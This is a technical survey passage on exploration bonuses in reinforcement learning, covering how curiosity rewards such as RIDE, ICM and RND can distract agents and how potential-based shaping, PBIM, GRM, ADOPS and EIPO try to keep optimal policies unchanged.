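Pursuing the goal yields more total reward than interacting with the objects at ω = 0.1 (0.78 against 0.38), but less at ω = 0.5 (0.93 against 1.89). The two are equal at ω = 0.744/(3.776 − 0.364), or about 0.22. Raileanu and Rocktäschel used both 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the task.

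If the doors do not lock and the goal gives a reward of 0.9 no matter when the agent arrives, the agent can collect both the curiosity bonus and the goal reward. For any ω between about 0.16 and 1.36, its best policy is to play with the objects for 120 steps and then walk to the goal at the last moment. The success rate alone would not show this delay. MiniGrid's own reward falls with every step, which makes such delays less attractive.

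For any two policies, the break-even value of the coefficient ω is the extrinsic return the agent gives up by switching from one to the other, divided by the intrinsic return it gains. Lowering ω far enough can therefore remove the bad behaviour, but Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that this may make the bonus less useful and does not guarantee in general that the optimal policies stay the same.

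### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of added reward that never changes which policies are optimal. Designers had already seen hand-written bonuses change which behaviour was best. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

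The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as its closeness to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so does every later term except the last, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

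Tasks with episodes need one more condition. The agent can influence where it is when the episode ends, so γᵀΦ(s_T) could lead it to finish in a state with a high potential. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The potential may also change during training, as a learned one does, provided each reward uses the potential in force when the agent left s and the one in force when it arrived at s′. The cancellation fails if a program stores old experience and later updates only one of these two values.

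Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a reward that depends only on a single transition must have this form to be safe in every possible environment. Other rewards can still be harmless in a particular environment.

A good potential can make learning much easier without changing which behaviour is best. Ideally, Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from s, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. For simple learners that keep a table of values, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting those values at Φ.

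### Why RIDE's distance is not a potential difference

If a door has potential 0 when closed and 1 when open, potential-based shaping with γ = 0.99 gives a reward of 0.99 for opening it and −1 for closing it. The closing comes a step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99 and the two rewards sum to zero. RIDE's distance is the same in both directions, so if that distance is d, opening and then closing the door gives d + 0.99d = 1.99d before the episodic count reduces it.

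No potential function could reproduce RIDE's bonus. The total from potential-based shaping depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. An agent in front of a closed door can open and close it, or try twice to walk through it. Both take two steps and end in the state where they began, so potential-based shaping must give them the same total. RIDE gives 1.99d for opening and closing the door and nothing for trying to walk through it.

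The episodic count makes the two-state loop less rewarding by dividing the reward, but the reward never becomes negative, so the agent never loses any of the bonus it has collected. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) note in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that E3B and NovelD are not potential-based either. These bonuses may leave the optimal policy unchanged in a given maze, but their form does not guarantee it.

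### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

A bonus that fades can change which policy is best early in training without changing which is best at the end. In the two-door example with ω = 0.5, the goal becomes the better choice once both bonuses have fallen below about 44% of their original size. ICM's bonus could fall that far if its forward model learned to predict the objects. RIDE's bonus would not fall that far, so the objects would remain the better choice however long the agent trained.

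*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) compared the two kinds of bonus in an environment with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 at every pull. The lasting bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, a measure of how varied they were. An agent that always pulls the right lever averages a task reward of 10 per step and gets no bonus. An agent that cycles through ten levers, including the right one, averages a task reward of only 1 per step but gets a bonus of about 23 per step, if the entropy uses natural logarithms. The trained agents alternated between the right lever and others.

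The other bonus was potential-based, with a potential equal to the number of different levers the agent had tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k for trying a new one and 0.9k − k for repeating an old one, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 whichever lever it pulls. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without a bonus, and they still settled on the right lever.

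A designer can also force a bonus to fade. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) lowers the bonus's coefficient in equal steps until it reaches zero before the end of training. After that, only the extrinsic reward remains, so the optimal policies are the same as in the original task. This works in practice only if the agent has enough training left to unlearn any bad behaviour it picked up from the bonus, and if it can keep reaching the extrinsic reward without the bonus.

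### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues worked out how to convert almost any bonus into a safe one. Their method, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (PBIM), pays the scaled bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. With N steps in total, the last payment is

−(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹

The division offsets the discount, so the final deduction exactly cancels the bonuses. At any point in the episode, the agent cannot change the deduction for bonuses it has already collected, and any further bonus adds an equal deduction.

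In the two-door example with ω = 0.5, the agent in the room of objects would collect 0.025 at each of 139 steps and then lose 7.6 at the last one. The goal is now the better choice at every value of ω. The bonus can still affect learning, presumably because the final loss takes time to propagate to the agent's value estimates for earlier steps.

The guarantee holds only if the task has episodes and the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Most empowerment bonuses fail the second condition. RIDE's bonus seems to meet it, since both the distance and the count are known as soon as the agent has acted.

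*Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), from Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, does not have to wait for the end of the episode. It can take each bonus back at any later step, or in instalments, as long as it eventually takes back the whole amount exactly once and never before paying it. PBIM's two conditions still apply. With a delay of one step, the payment at step t is

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ

With a steady bonus of 0.025, the agent then receives 0.025 once and loses about 0.00025 at each later step, so it gains only when the bonus rises. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM can express every potential-based reward. In small grid worlds, both conversions kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy.

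### Correcting a bonus only when it changes the ranking

PBIM and GRM remove helpful incentives along with harmful ones. If a bonus exactly copies the extrinsic reward, adding it doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, yet GRM would cancel it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* to prove that potential-based methods cannot express every safe bonus.

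Their alternative, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does and steps in only when the bonus would reverse a comparison. It uses separate estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic returns. Write V for the return the current policy expects from a state, Q for the return it expects if it first takes a particular action there, and E and I for extrinsic and intrinsic. ADOPS adds a correction to the bonus:

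- If Q_E < V_E, the action is worse for the task than the policy's average. The correction is the smaller of 0 and V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If Q_E ≥ V_E, the action is at least as good as the average. The correction is the larger of 0 and V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I.

Suppose the agent in the two-door example currently picks each door half the time, with ω = 0.5.

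1. Its expected extrinsic return is half of 0.744, or 0.372. Its expected intrinsic return is the average of 0.182 and 1.888, or 1.035. The total is 1.407.
2. The room of objects is worth 1.888 in total but nothing to the task. ADOPS lowers its bonus by 0.481 + ε, which brings the total just below 1.407.
3. The door to the goal is worth 0.926 in total, although it is the better choice for the task. ADOPS raises its bonus by 0.481, to reach 1.407.

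The goal is now ahead by only ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷. The correction restores the right order at this step but gives the agent little incentive to prefer the goal.

ADOPS does not require episodes, and the bonus can depend on later actions. However, its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training ends in a *stable* policy, roughly one that the agent could not improve by changing a single action in a single state. In practice, the estimates come from neural networks and are poor early in training.

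### Shaping over what the agent knows

Potentials usually depend only on the physical state, such as the agent's distance from the goal. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell let them also depend on the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards. They treat learning as a decision problem, called a *Bayes-Adaptive Markov Decision Process* (BAMDP), in which each state combines the physical state with this history. An agent can then reach a better state by moving somewhere useful or learning something useful.

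The value of such a state has two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the return the agent could expect from its physical situation if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is the increase due to what it has learned. Suppose an agent stands before two doors, one of which hides a prize worth 1, and it may open only one door. Without information, it can expect 0.5. If it has read a sign showing which door hides the prize, it can expect 1, so the opportunity is worth 0.5 and the information another 0.5.

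Bonuses mislead the agent unless they track one of these values. Learning that part of a maze is empty is valuable because the agent can then search the rest. Watching static has no value, however large the prediction error. Similarly, a RIDE agent that keeps moving a useless ball usually gains neither information nor opportunity.

A potential φ over histories h gives the added reward

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

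Lidayan and colleagues prove two guarantees for rewards of this form. One concerns *meta-reinforcement learning*, where an outer system trains a learning agent to do well across many environments. If the outer system adds a reward of this form, the best learning agent stays the same. No other form guarantees this in every case.

The test used a two-armed slot machine with ten pulls, where one arm paid with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm had paid out first. This potential helped the outer system find the best strategy sooner. When the same number was used directly as a reward, the resulting agents stuck with that arm, even if it was the one with probability 0.1.

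The other guarantee is for ordinary reinforcement learning and requires a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit, such as the number of different levers tried. Such a potential can eventually rise only by negligible amounts, after which no policy can gain much from it. For any margin, there is therefore a point in training after which the policy that maximises the combined reward comes within that margin of the best extrinsic return. RIDE has no obvious potential of this kind. The total bonus collected so far never falls, but it has no upper limit because the episodic count resets.

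An experiment in Mountain Car compared three ways of rewarding the car for getting away from the bottom of the valley. A direct reward for its current distance led the agent to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the episode and the bonuses. Classic potential-based shaping with the same distance was safe but did not help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back to gain speed. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, which does not fall when the car rolls back, the agent reached the goal sooner.

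Lidayan and colleagues also sketch a safe version of curiosity, in which one potential is the best accuracy the forward model has achieved so far on a fixed set of transitions and a second marks unfamiliar states. Watching television static could not raise that accuracy indefinitely, so it would eventually stop producing a bonus.

### A safe optimum can still mean a failed run

All these guarantees apply to optimal policies, or to the policies an agent reaches once training has converged. They don't cover how long training takes to converge, or whether it does so within a realistic budget. Forbes, Wang and colleagues showed how much this matters on Montezuma's Revenge, where they gave agents an RND bonus, either unmodified or converted by one of the methods above.

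With PBIM, the agents almost immediately learned to stand still, and they never received any extrinsic reward. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and at that length, with a discount factor of 0.99, PBIM's final adjustment multiplies the accumulated bonus by about 10¹⁹. GRM with a one-step delay did much better but still scored significantly below plain RND, over ten runs for each of two versions. PIES did well at first, but its performance dropped quickly as its bonus approached zero at the halfway point of training, and it never recovered.

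Plain RND has no guarantee, but none of the three earlier methods beat it. All three versions of ADOPS did better than those methods. The best version phased in its corrections so they were weak while the value estimates were poor. Forbes and colleagues found it significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

Malegaonkar and colleagues found an even larger gap between the best policy and what agents learned in a task called MysteryPath. The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and any wrong step sends it back to the start, so it must find the path by trial and error and remember it. When only success was rewarded, agents using five kinds of memory network succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. A perfect agent never incurs this penalty, so the best policy is unchanged, but the success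 rate fell to zero for all five networks. The agents stayed on tiles already shown to be safe until time ran out. Adding E3B's or NovelD's bonus raised the success rates of the two best networks to between 55% and 59%.

In another version, agents received a reward of 0.1/128, or about 0.00078, for each step back onto a tile they already knew. An endless stream of these rewards is worth 0.00078/0.005, or about 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. The optimal policy was again unchanged, yet success without an exploration bonus fell to between 2% and 7%. Keeping the coefficient below the break-even point therefore doesn't protect an agent from distraction in practice. Before the agent has learned to reach the goal reliably, even a very small immediate reward may offer a higher expected return than trying to reach the goal.

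### Tasks where a bonus cannot change the optimum

In some tasks, even a bonus that is not potential-based leaves the best policy unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this for a memory test called TinyReproduce. The agent sees a sequence of ten symbols on a fixed schedule and must then repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode, and the agent's view stays the same while it answers.

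The agent's actions affect what it sees only by changing the length of the episode, which each correct answer extends. If the bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far, a longer episode includes every bonus from a shorter one and possibly more. Answering correctly therefore maximises both the extrinsic reward and the bonus, whatever the bonus coefficient. If the extrinsic reward comes only at the end of the episode, the proof also requires a discount factor above 0.9, so that one more correct answer increases the discounted reward despite delaying it.

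E3B meets the conditions exactly. NovelD's bonus also depends on the next observation, so a small difference, at most the size of one bonus, is possible. In the experiments, neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. RIDE would give no bonus while the agent was answering, because the view does not change.

In a maze, by contrast, the agent's actions determine what it sees, and a policy that never reaches the goal can visit more new states than one that does.

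### What a perfect bonus-seeker would learn

The guarantees so far measure a bonus against the extrinsic reward. One can also measure it against exploration itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that an agent that perfectly maximised any of several standard bonuses would not gather the most informative experience.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. In *play* mode, the display stays on, and each button press produces a digit that the agent controls and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works.

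Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspected could write a realistic record of the display by choosing digits and flipping coins. An agent that played cannot work out what it would have learned by inspecting, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. Viteri and colleagues measure the information lost by each choice as the worst-case error in reproducing the missing answer, which is 0 for inspecting and 1/2 for playing.

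Three familiar kinds of bonus favour play:

- A count bonus pays more with the display on, because the agent then sees a greater variety of observations. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.
- Prediction-error rewards keep paying for the coin flips, since the agent can never predict the colour.
- Empowerment is higher in play, because the agent controls the digit only while the display is on.

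Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. Viteri and colleagues tested four, each computed from the probability the agent assigns to every possible world before an observation (q) and after it (p). Summed over the possible worlds, information gain is p log₂(p/q), the Brier reward is (p − q)², the Hellinger reward is (√p − √q)², and the absolute reward is |p − q|. With any discount factor below 1, all four favour inspection.

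The absolute reward and information gain favour different choices in a separate example, where four unknown bits give 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Without discounting, the absolute reward is 1.875 for learning all four at once and 1 for each bit learned separately, so the agent gets more reward, 3 in total, by learning less. Information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one. The table gives the optimal choices for a discount factor of at least 0.9 but below 1, except for the count result, which is for a fixed horizon.

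| Bonus | Inspects the alarm machine? | Learns all four bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Count | no | not analysed |
| Prediction error | no | not analysed |
| Empowerment | no | not analysed |
| Information gain | yes | yes |
| Brier | yes | yes |
| Hellinger | yes | no |
| Absolute | yes | no |

If the agent does not discount, even information gain may not make inspecting score higher than playing. Every policy on the alarm machine then collects the same total of two bits, because waiting makes the agent almost certain in the end. Playing therefore scores as well as inspecting, though it never settles whether the alarm will ring. This happens because there are infinitely many possible delays. If the agent considers only finitely many worlds and gives each a positive probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain and a higher total Brier reward.

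These results are about exact optima, and an agent in training might try both modes many times before settling on one. Viteri and colleagues did not analyse RIDE, but its formula also seems to favour play. Once the display is off, the agent's view hardly ever changes, so the distance between embeddings is nearly always zero. With the display on, the digit reveals which button the agent pressed, so encoding it would help an inverse model identify the action, and each change of digit would then earn a bonus. The episodic count would shrink that bonus, but inspection would still earn less than play.

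## What unwanted behaviour have exploration bonuses produced?

An agent trained with an exploration bonus can do worse at its task than one trained without it, for any of three reasons. The bonus may make distraction optimal, so that the agent earns more combined reward by ignoring the task than by doing it, as in the two-door example at ω = 0.5. The agent may get stuck and never learn to do the task, even though doing it would earn more combined reward. Or exploration may only delay the agent in learning the task.

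The remedy depends on why the agent is distracted. More training helps if the distraction has only delayed the agent, but not if the distraction earns the highest combined return from task reward and bonus. A guarantee about optimal policies, such as GRM's, rules out a bad optimum but does not keep a learner from getting stuck. To find the cause, researchers have to compare the combined returns of the distraction and the intended behaviour, and check what longer training does. Few studies of unwanted behaviour do either, so the cause is often uncertain.

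### Skulls, flowers and doorways

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent was collecting all the extrinsic reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept returning to danger. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another Atari game, Pitfall!. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the RND bonus for them high.

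The way Burda and colleagues computed returns may have contributed to the agent's dancing beside skulls. They let the intrinsic return continue after the agent died, because an agent that loses all future bonuses at death might avoid any risky manoeuvre. The agent therefore lost less by dying beside a skull than it would have under an ordinary episodic return. They did not measure how much the dancing hurt performance. The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for PPO without a bonus, so the bonus helped overall. The dancing may have done little harm beyond taking time that the agent could have spent looking for new rewards.

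A bonus based on a forward model did much worse in the same game. Burda and colleagues changed RND's predictor so that it predicted the random embedding of the *next* observation from the current observation and the action. The agent then moved back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400 points. The simulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so the predictor cannot reliably predict whether an agent near a doorway will go through it on the next step, and the prediction error never disappears. The agent behaved similarly in Private Eye, where it scored 33 points, compared with 105 for PPO without a bonus and 8,666 for RND. But in Venture it scored 1,712, while plain PPO scored zero.

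*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects AI researchers' and developers' accounts of surprising behaviour. In one account, Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red with a bonus for every screen that did not closely match an earlier one. The agent soon found its way outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn the bonus, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

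That fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than walking somewhere new did, so it would not have helped with a large animation. It is also unclear what caused the distraction. The rest of the map contains many new screens, so exploring it might have earned a larger bonus in the long run, but the flowers gave a bonus immediately.

### Games that need little exploration

Bonuses can also hurt when the agent would have found the reward anyway. IMPALA can learn the first level of Super Mario Bros without a bonus. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that on this level, an agent with ICM's bonus added to the extrinsic reward converged later and to a lower score than the other agents. The lower score suggests that the bonus did more than slow learning, although longer training might have closed the gap.

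In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison on Atari games. They added pseudo-counts, RND or ICM to the Rainbow learning algorithm and trained each agent for 200 million frames. They tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings on the other games.

The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and one version of pseudo-counts reached 5,000, while ε-greedy exploration did poorly. On five other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and on one of them, Gravitar, ε-greedy did clearly better.

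The harm appeared on a set of five games that includes four easy ones. Pseudo-counts lowered the score on every game except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy. NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights without changing the reward, always did at least as well as ε-greedy. This fits Ali Taïga and colleagues' explanation that bonuses distort the reward.

Part of the problem may have been tuning, since a bonus coefficient that suits a game with very rare rewards can be too large for a game with frequent ones. Pseudo-count bonuses also shrink with experience, so the agents might have caught up with more than 200 million frames of training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the bonus only slowed learning or did lasting harm to performance.

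### Letting the task set the size of the bonus

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) responded to these results with *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO), a method that adjusts the size of the bonus during training. The agent should maximise the combined reward, but only among policies that earn the most extrinsic reward possible.

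Nobody knows that best return in advance. EIPO therefore trains two policies. The *extrinsic policy* learns from the extrinsic reward alone and serves as a stand-in for the best one. The *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + α) rᵉ + λ rⁱ

where λ is a fixed starting coefficient and α is a number, never negative, that EIPO adjusts. Dividing the whole sum by 1 + α does not change which policy is best, so this amounts to a bonus coefficient of ω = λ/(1 + α). Raising α from 0 to 1 halves the influence of the bonus.

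Training then alternates between the two policies:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the extrinsic policy learns from the experience this produces.
2. When the objective stops improving, they switch roles. The extrinsic policy acts, and the mixed policy learns.
3. After the mixed policy's turn to learn, EIPO estimates how much extrinsic return each policy earns and updates α ← α − β (mixed return − extrinsic policy's return), where β is a step size.

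If the mixed policy earns 6, the extrinsic policy earns 10, and β = 0.05, then α rises by 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2. Starting from 0.5, α becomes 0.7, and the bonus's coefficient falls from 0.67λ to 0.59λ. If the mixed policy earned more than the extrinsic one, α would fall and the bonus would gain influence.

Each policy learns from the other's experience, which saves data but works only if the two behave similarly. EIPO therefore limits how far apart a single update can move them.

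Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small world with a built-in distraction. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. Objects in a corridor at the bottom changed places every episode, which kept producing an RND bonus. Over five runs, the agent with plain RND did worse than the agent with no bonus, and EIPO did best. Its α fell during the first half-million steps, while the agent was still searching, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the reward.

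They then ran each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games and measured how likely a run with one method was to outscore a run with another, averaged over the games. For RND against no bonus, this probability was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding RND was about as likely to hurt as to help. For EIPO with an RND bonus, it was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose coefficient shrank on a fixed schedule. α rose during training in most games but fell in some. In Carnival, it fell late in training, as the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces the bonus would not have reproduced this. On the games where RND beats training without a bonus, EIPO scored about as well as RND, so it improved on other games without getting worse at hard exploration.

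In about a third of comparisons, an agent without a bonus did at least as well as EIPO. EIPO's gains were less consistent with ICM's bonus than with RND's, possibly because Chen and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for RND. Until at least one policy finds some extrinsic reward, both policies' extrinsic returns are zero and α does not change. EIPO can therefore correct a bonus that draws the agent away from a reward it has found, but not one that keeps both policies from finding the reward.

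### How much does behaviour change?

Scores do not show how a bonus changes an agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured these changes on five MiniGrid maps. In the two DoorKey maps, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Empty is a single bare room. FourRooms places the agent and the goal at random in four connected rooms. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one.

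The experiments used PPO with three exploration bonuses: a lifetime count, ICM, and a "max entropy" bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. Each bonus was tested alone and with GRM, which later subtracts the bonus rewards already given, with ten runs of every combination on each map.

Their measure, *policy divergence*, compares where two agents spend their time. If S(x) is the number of steps an agent spends on tile x out of 5,000, and S′(x) is the same number for an agent trained without a bonus, then

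divergence = (1/5000) Σ |S(x) − S′(x)|

The divergence is 0 if both agents spend the same time on every tile and 2 if they never use the same tile. An agent that divides its time 60–40 between two tiles has a divergence of 0.4 from one that divides it 40–60. The table gives averages over ten layouts, first for the bonus alone and then with GRM.

| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
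|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Max entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

In FourRooms, the clearest case of distraction, five of the six kinds of agent with a bonus earned less extrinsic reward on average than the agent without one. The exception was max entropy with GRM. The bonuses also did not lead the agents to cover more of the map. Agents with the max entropy or ICM bonus spent much of their time searching the first room and its neighbours. With GRM, they moved between rooms more directly.

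A large divergence from the agent without a bonus is not in itself harmful, because that agent was often a poor standard. In Empty, the fastest route follows the top wall and then the right-hand wall, since every extra turn takes a step. The agent without a bonus sometimes went another way, while the max entropy agent almost always took the fastest route, so it had a high divergence and a better policy. In RedBlueDoors, training without a bonus failed in two of the ten runs, while the count and ICM agents succeeded in all ten and moved more like an ideal agent. On the larger DoorKey map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

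Some of the divergence probably has nothing to do with the bonus. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the bonus coefficient separately for each map. In RedBlueDoors, they chose one millionth for both max entropy and ICM, yet these had the map's highest divergences. The count bonus had a coefficient of 1 and a divergence of only 0.50. A bonus multiplied by one millionth might influence an agent that has not yet earned any reward, but it is negligible beside an extrinsic reward close to 1. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation. The study does not report the divergence between separate groups of agents trained without a bonus, which would show how large these differences are.

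The length of training is uncertain too. The paper gives it as 20.48 million frames in one place, 10 million in another and 2 million in a third. Its settings (16 parallel environments, 128 frames each per update and 1,000 updates) imply about 2.05 million. If the 2.05 million figure is right, many agents may still have been learning when training stopped. GRM's guarantee concerns optimal policies, so incomplete training could explain why GRM lowered the divergence in only five of the twelve pairs in the table.

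### When solving the task is still the best policy

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, separated a bad optimum from a stuck learner more cleanly, using a bonus with a fixed upper limit. The agent has three "needs": to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or changing a door brings the matching need down to zero. The agent's *drive*, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the bonus is the amount by which the drive falls:

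rⁱ = D(before) − D(after)

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The intermediate values cancel over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total bonus can never exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent a shortcut by making MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks, reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode gives the full reward of 0.75. Each later use rewards the agent only for however much the needs have grown back since.

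The shortcut mostly prevented the agent from learning the task. In DoorKey-8x8, PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a small Key Corridor task, it solved 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. In one DoorKey setting, fewer runs succeeded with the bonus and the reset (1 of 20) than with no bonus (11 of 20).

Yet solving the task remained the better policy. An agent that does not solve the task can earn at most 0.75 per episode. One that presses once and then walks straight to the goal earns the 0.75 plus most of the goal reward. Metoyer computed the best return from this strategy for 200 DoorKey layouts, allowing a second press just before the goal. The lowest was 1.46, about twice the maximum for an agent that fails. This calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, but the trained agents saw only part of it.

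The agents' policies stayed close to random, rather than settling into constant button-pressing. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. They still collected 93% to 96% of the maximum bonus.

The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically after about 27,000 of the two million training steps, so the goal was not too hard to find. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only seven had begun to learn the task.

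Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. Near-random behaviour includes enough presses to keep the needs low, so the agent can earn almost the whole bonus without learning anything. Within each batch of experience, PPO also rescales its estimates of how good each action was. Frequent small rewards from pressing may set that scale and obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A price on pressing solved the problem. The table shows the results for one DoorKey setting, with 20 runs at each price.

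| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Before running the experiment, Metoyer predicted that only about three runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 for pressing. In a simplified version of the maze, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so even a small penalty was enough to remove the incentive. The study tested no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1.

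Agents without the reset action sometimes found another loop. When their needs grew quickly, many repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again throughout the episode. In DoorKey, this happened in 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/30 per step, but in none when they grew by 1/160. At an even faster growth rate, agents in this loop had a negative total bonus, between −1.54 and −1.27, because their other needs kept rising. None persisted with the loop in the Key Corridor task, or in DoorKey once Metoyer turned off PPO's rescaling.

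A different bonus produced behaviour that looked the same but had a different cause. Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for every pickup and door change, with no upper limit. All 20 agents exploited it, with about 297 pickups and a total bonus of 77 per episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1, so in this case the loop did earn more than going straight to the goal.

### What carries over to RIDE

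Metoyer's bonus differs from RIDE's in that it comes from hand-picked events instead of distances in a learned embedding, it has an upper limit, and the agent can reset it with one action. Metoyer did not test RIDE. All the experiments used PPO, mostly with the same settings, and none varied the entropy coefficient, which affects how random a policy stays.

If near-random behaviour already collects most of the available bonus, the bonus gives the agent little reason to improve. RIDE has no fixed limit on the bonus per episode, so distraction can be optimal, but the agent could also get stuck on a worse policy while learning. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed RIDE's episodic count, the agent got caught in a loop between two states. Their experiment does not show whether the loop was the best policy or just an easy one to learn.

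RIDE's closest equivalent to the needs is its episodic count. One of the untested cases Metoyer lists is a novelty bonus whose memory the agent can reset. A RIDE agent cannot reset its count, but it can get around the count by moving objects.

Penalising the unwanted action would be harder under RIDE than in Metoyer's experiment, where the reset was a separate action with no legitimate use. A RIDE agent moves a useless ball with the same actions that it needs for a key, so a penalty for picking up objects would discourage it from picking up either one.

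### Rewards found by search

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used automatic search to look for a bonus without such weaknesses. The bonus was based on four needs, tied to new views, pickups, drops, and opening or closing things. Twelve numbers set how much each need counted, how far an event lowered it and how fast it grew back. Two search methods each tried 120 combinations of these numbers on DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, a task in which the agent unlocks a door and picks up a box.

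The more sophisticated method selected a bonus that mainly rewarded new views and the first pickup, drop and door change in each episode. This bonus also helped on a larger Key Corridor task that was not used in the search. The success rate on that task, averaged over all of training, was 46%, compared with 6% for an episodic count bonus and 0.4% for no bonus.

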